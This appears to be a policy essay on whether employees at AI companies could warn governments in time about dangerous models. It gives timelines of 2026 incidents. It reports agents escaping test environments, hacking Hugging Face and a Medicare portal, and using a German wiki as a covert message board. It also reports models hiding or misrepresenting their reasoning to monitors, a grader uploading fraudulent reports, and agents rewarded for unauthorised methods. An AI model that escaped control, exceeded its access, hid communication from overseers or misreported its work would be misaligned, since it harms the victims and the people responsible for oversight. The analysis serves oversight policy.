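Fraud is in some ways easy for whistleblowers to report, because it leaves invoices and bank records, a court can decide whether it happened, and everyone agrees that it is illegal. An employee who reports that an AI company faked a safety test is in much the same position, so the research on fraud is a fairly good guide to such reports.

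An engineer who thinks a model could escape its test environment is more like Boisjoly. She is making a forecast from a few worrying results, and competent colleagues may disagree with her. We can't learn from studies of fraud how often people in her position are right. Rewards also seem less likely to improve such reports, because the False Claims Act pays only people whose claims succeed, and a forecast may never be proved right or wrong.

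An AI company or a government tester can often repeat a worrying test many times and show the results to someone who doubts them, whereas Thiokol could not launch a shuttle in freezing weather just to see whether the seals would hold. Repeating a test works less well for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

The two warnings that reached an outside regulator both concerned a rule that the company seemed to have broken. Two cases prove very little, but the pattern is plausible because officials can enforce a rule without settling an argument among experts. Officials who receive a danger report under SB 53 have no such rule to enforce. The report may also go to an agency that wants to use the model, as NASA wanted to launch, so an employee would do better to choose an office with no such interest.

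Employees at AI companies may also have less time to warn. The typical fraud in ACFE's survey ran for a year, and a tip in the eleventh month would still have saved some of the money. Boisjoly had six months, long enough for an AI company to train and release a new model. Hyundai could recall its cars after Kim's report, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot get them back. A warning about such a model therefore has to arrive before the release.

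## What have AI insiders disclosed so far, and how early?

Since 2024, people inside AI companies have revealed a hidden break-in, rushed safety tests and internal models that they think are too dangerous to release. They have mostly told journalists, and usually after the event. There is no publicly known case of a government first learning of a serious AI incident from a company's staff.

Lead times are hard to calculate because most of these cases have no known insider report to count from. The dates do often give an upper limit, which is the time between the first signs staff saw and the day outsiders found out. A government could have had that much notice only if an employee had reported those signs immediately.

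### What employees told newspapers in 2024

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. Executives told staff at a meeting that April and informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. No customer data had been taken, and the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the break-in on July 4, 2024. Anyone at the meeting could have alerted officials about 15 months before the article appeared, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to judge who the hacker worked for. But an employee who went to the FBI would have been overriding the executives' decision not to inform it.

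In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet its May 13 launch date. A government that learned of this when the tests began would have had only days to react, and no American agency had clear power to delay the launch. Daniel Kokotajlo gave his second-hand account of the Bing test in India about two years after the test took place.

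### Seven weeks of signs before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI staff saw several signs of trouble before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, covers a technical report that OpenAI published that August. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled further dates from a talk the company gave at a security conference. Together they give this sequence:

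- In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and using an internal system as a message board.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the message board and decided that the test could continue.
- On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages and cancelled the login details that the agents had obtained, but within four days the agents had found another way to communicate.
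- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch, apparently without suspecting that the agents were its own.
- On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that had turned up in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised what had happened.

An employee could therefore have warned a government roughly 50 days before Hugging Face's announcement, or 19 days before if only the June alert seemed serious enough. However, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that Hugging Face was in danger, so the employee could only have reported that agents kept escaping their test environment and that the company kept running the tests. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But its on-call staff had the logs and did not see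 an emergency, so a lawyer in the attorney general's office might not have seen one either.

The two employees who told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models gave a more useful warning, because their claim did not depend on reading one log correctly. They gave it months before the breach, though the exact date is not public. Theirs is the only staff report known to have preceded one of the 2026 incidents. As far as outsiders can tell, it stayed within the company until after the breach.

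### A German wiki and an Australian Medicare portal

In May and June 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it to exchange messages. A moderator began deleting the pages in June. In late August, two researchers searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents found the edits and traced them to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

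Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki before the story appeared on September 4, and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The researchers also found that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, is therefore probably wrong that nobody noticed until late August.

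Four people told the news agency that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation but admitted that its incident reporting needed to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

These sources revealed how long OpenAI had known, which the outside researchers could only have guessed. No official is known to have heard about the wiki before the story came out, although some had asked about other incidents. In a post cited by Koch et al., Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, accused OpenAI of "refusing to tell" lawmakers about those incidents.

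The Medicare breach has the clearest dates because an Australian minister published almost 100 pages of emails and texts about it at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on those messages. On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

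OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of past runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

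The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI may not have known about it for the first 54 days, but it then knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The government took the last nine days to pass the message on. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and objected to its use of a public inbox (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI responded that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information.

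An OpenAI employee who had seen the August record could have alerted Australia about four weeks sooner. The warning would not have prevented the breach, but Services Australia could have closed the security hole earlier. But if the employee had used the same inbox, the message might have gone unread for just as long.

### What OpenAI found in its own records

OpenAI disclosed many more cases once it began searching its past training and testing runs. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company announced six on September 16, along with a new disclosure process. Later that month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had accessed data on US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. The company did not know about incidents at the education and commerce departments and the SEC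 when they happened, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026).

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public list had 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. The four entries added most recently were all from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. But the company had become faster, disclosing the latest case, which happened on October 6, within ten days.

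In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

OpenAI's new process lets any employee flag a suspected incident. The company aims to publish clear cases within six business days. It allows 12 business days for cases that need a minor investigation and longer for complex cases that involve third parties. A breach like the one at Medicare would probably fall in the last group. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

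The process could reduce the need for whistleblowers, and its deadlines help them judge whether a disclosure is late. If a colleague flagged a simple case a month ago and OpenAI has published nothing, an employee has a reason to ask why. But the deadlines are voluntary, so missing one probably breaks no law unless OpenAI has also written them into its SB 53 framework.

### Did staff stay silent?

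The table lists the main cases and the earliest known date a government could have learned of each. Officials may have known earlier in cases where the source was a news story.

| What happened | When staff knew or could have known | When a government learned | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker enters OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 4, 2024 | People familiar with the matter, to the press |
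| OpenAI rushes tests of GPT-4o, spring 2024 | Before the launch on May 13 | July 12, 2024 | Employees, to the press |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Late May, for the first signs | July 16 | The victim |
| Agents use a German wiki as a message board, May and June 2026 | Some weeks before September 4 | September 4 | Outside researchers |
| Agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, June 19, 2026 | By August 12 | September 10 | The company |
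| Agents access US government websites, 2026 | Unclear | By late September | The company |
| Staff come to think internal models are unsafe to release, 2026 | Unclear | November 24 | People familiar with the debates, to the press |

OpenAI itself disclosed most of the incidents of 2026, in a list of 19 cases. Critics of the company often say that victims and outsiders exposed the incidents, not OpenAI or its staff, but this is true mainly of Hugging Face and the German wiki, the two cases that first showed the public how serious the problem was. OpenAI set up its list only after the Hugging Face breach, and it might not have searched its records so thoroughly if Hugging Face had stayed quiet.

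No employee is known to have been the first to tell a government about any of the four breaches in the table. This is weaker evidence of silence than it seems, because OpenAI apparently did not know about the Medicare breach or the visits to US government websites when they happened, so its staff had nothing to report at the time. Only the Hugging Face and wiki cases clearly test whether employees would report something they had seen, and both involve the same company in the same summer.

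Employees may also have made confidential reports, and California's first yearly summary of such reports is not due until 2027. If someone at OpenAI had written to the state's attorney general in June about escaping agents, the public might still not know.

The Australian documents are more informative. They show staff at Services Australia checking from scratch whether the security hole existed, and senior officials hearing about it days later. If an employee had warned those offices earlier, the emails would probably mention it. In the other cases, outsiders can say only that no staff report has become public.

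Because leaks are visible and confidential reports are not, the public record also probably makes insiders seem keener on the press than they are.

### Resignations, a letter and an anonymous alarm

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter dated July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter shows that concern is common among people who work with these systems. But it came out 12 days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and it didn't give officials a test result to check or a company to inspect.

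Public resignations have the same weakness. Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic in September drew attention because he had worked there, but it was mainly a judgement about where AI is heading. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control*, on a researcher who quit with a warning of existential risk, describes insiders demanding enforceable treaties and a global licensing regime. Legislators can use opinions like these when deciding whether to regulate AI, but investigators learn very little from them about which model is dangerous.

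The warning that Axios reported on November 24 was more detailed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Several employees also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

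This is one of the few insider warnings made before the models it concerned were released. But the story doesn't name a model or give test results, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the safety staff. Some of the sources worked outside the companies. Officials could still use the story to decide what to ask for, starting with the latest containment tests of each company's strongest unreleased model.

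The companies did not deny that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Officials cannot determine from either response whether the models are under control now.

### Why insiders may not see a danger in time

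Better legal protection would not have produced an early report of the Medicare breach, because OpenAI found it only when it reviewed old records. After its review, OpenAI said it had extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic of this kind, which implies that some of that traffic had previously gone unmonitored. Employees can report a lack of monitoring even when nobody has noticed an incident. Two of them told OpenAI's executives that nobody was watching, and a warning of that kind can come months before any harm.

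Even when staff notice something, each may see only a small part of it. In the Hugging Face case, one team saw the message board in May and on-call staff saw it again in June, but the company did not connect its agents with the attack until four days after the victim's announcement. Secrecy between teams makes this worse. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted work on some models to approved staff, who had to check that a colleague was on the same project before discussing it. The company was worried about spies, and the 2023 break-in gave it some reason to be. But the restriction also meant that safety researchers outside a project might not know a model existed, and so could not warn anyone about it.

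The number of incidents is another obstacle. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, according to unnamed sources in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Most were not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's figures help explain the total. One of its models tried to escape the test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in which it could not complete the task any other way, so a hundred thousand such runs would produce 1,500 attempts. Reporting all of them would overwhelm the attorney general's office, so an employee would need to identify the worst ones.

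Experts also disagree about what the incidents mean. Some people at OpenAI thought the Hugging Face breach was a one-off caused by unusual tests on an unreleased model. Many security specialists thought basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents. Some insiders in the November story believed researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

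People from different groups would give an official contradictory advice, but they disagree much less about the facts. None of them disputes that agents got out of their test environments. Officials can ask how often that has happened and who was watching without first deciding who is right about the future of AI.

Once an agent starts to misbehave, a report to a government will usually come too late to stop it. The intruders at Hugging Face took control of several of its computer clusters less than 13 hours after first gaining a foothold. The agent in Australia got into the Medicare portal in the early hours of one morning. In both cases, only someone able to switch off the agents could have stopped them in time.

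### Fewer people to notice

AI companies increasingly use models to check the work of other models, so fewer people see what the models do. In one case on OpenAI's list, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The model that graded its work did not consistently mark this as a problem. In the October 6 case, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

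The technical report on the Hugging Face breach states that models sometimes received a reward for completing a task by an unauthorised method, which teaches them to use such methods again. A person reading the logs might have objected and, if the company ignored the objection, gone to an official, whereas an automated monitor alerts only the people the company has chosen.

This will probably become a bigger limit on whistleblowing. Ziosi and co-authors expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and warn that California will have to deal with the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. If models designed the experiments, ran them and wrote up the results, a lab's human managers might see only the summaries. The November story suggests that they might also be unable to trust the models' explanations of their own reasoning.

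Automation does help whistleblowers in one way, because models usually leave detailed logs of what they do, whereas human researchers may leave little record of a conversation about cutting corners. OpenAI found most of the cases on its list by going back through such logs. If the company keeps the logs and the agents have not altered them, one employee with broad access could discover more than a whole team could have noticed at the time.

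### What safety staff see before a release

The case for relying on insiders is much stronger for dangers that begin when a company releases a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its testers had about seven months to find problems. If a tester had found that the model could guide a novice through making a virus, a government could have heard about it long before the public had access.

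Staff also had some notice of problems with Astra, the model OpenAI unveiled in early September 2026. On July 19, an internal model from the same family used material other agents had left behind to give itself administrator access to part of the company's systems. Employees who investigated this had roughly six weeks to warn someone before the launch. They might not have known that the released version would behave the same way, but they could have told an official what to test for.

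How much warning a government could get before a launch varies a great deal, as the hurried tests of GPT-4o show. It also depends on staff running the right test early. If they find a danger two days before the launch, the government can get at most two days' warning, even if they spent months on other tests.

In the breaches of 2026, unreleased models did much of the damage, including at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, while OpenAI was still training or testing them. An employee who wants to warn about that kind of danger has to speak up before the company gives the model tools and a possible route to the internet, which can happen before release. There may be no test results to show anyone at that point, and the best evidence may be a missing safeguard, such as a monitoring system that does not cover the new training run.
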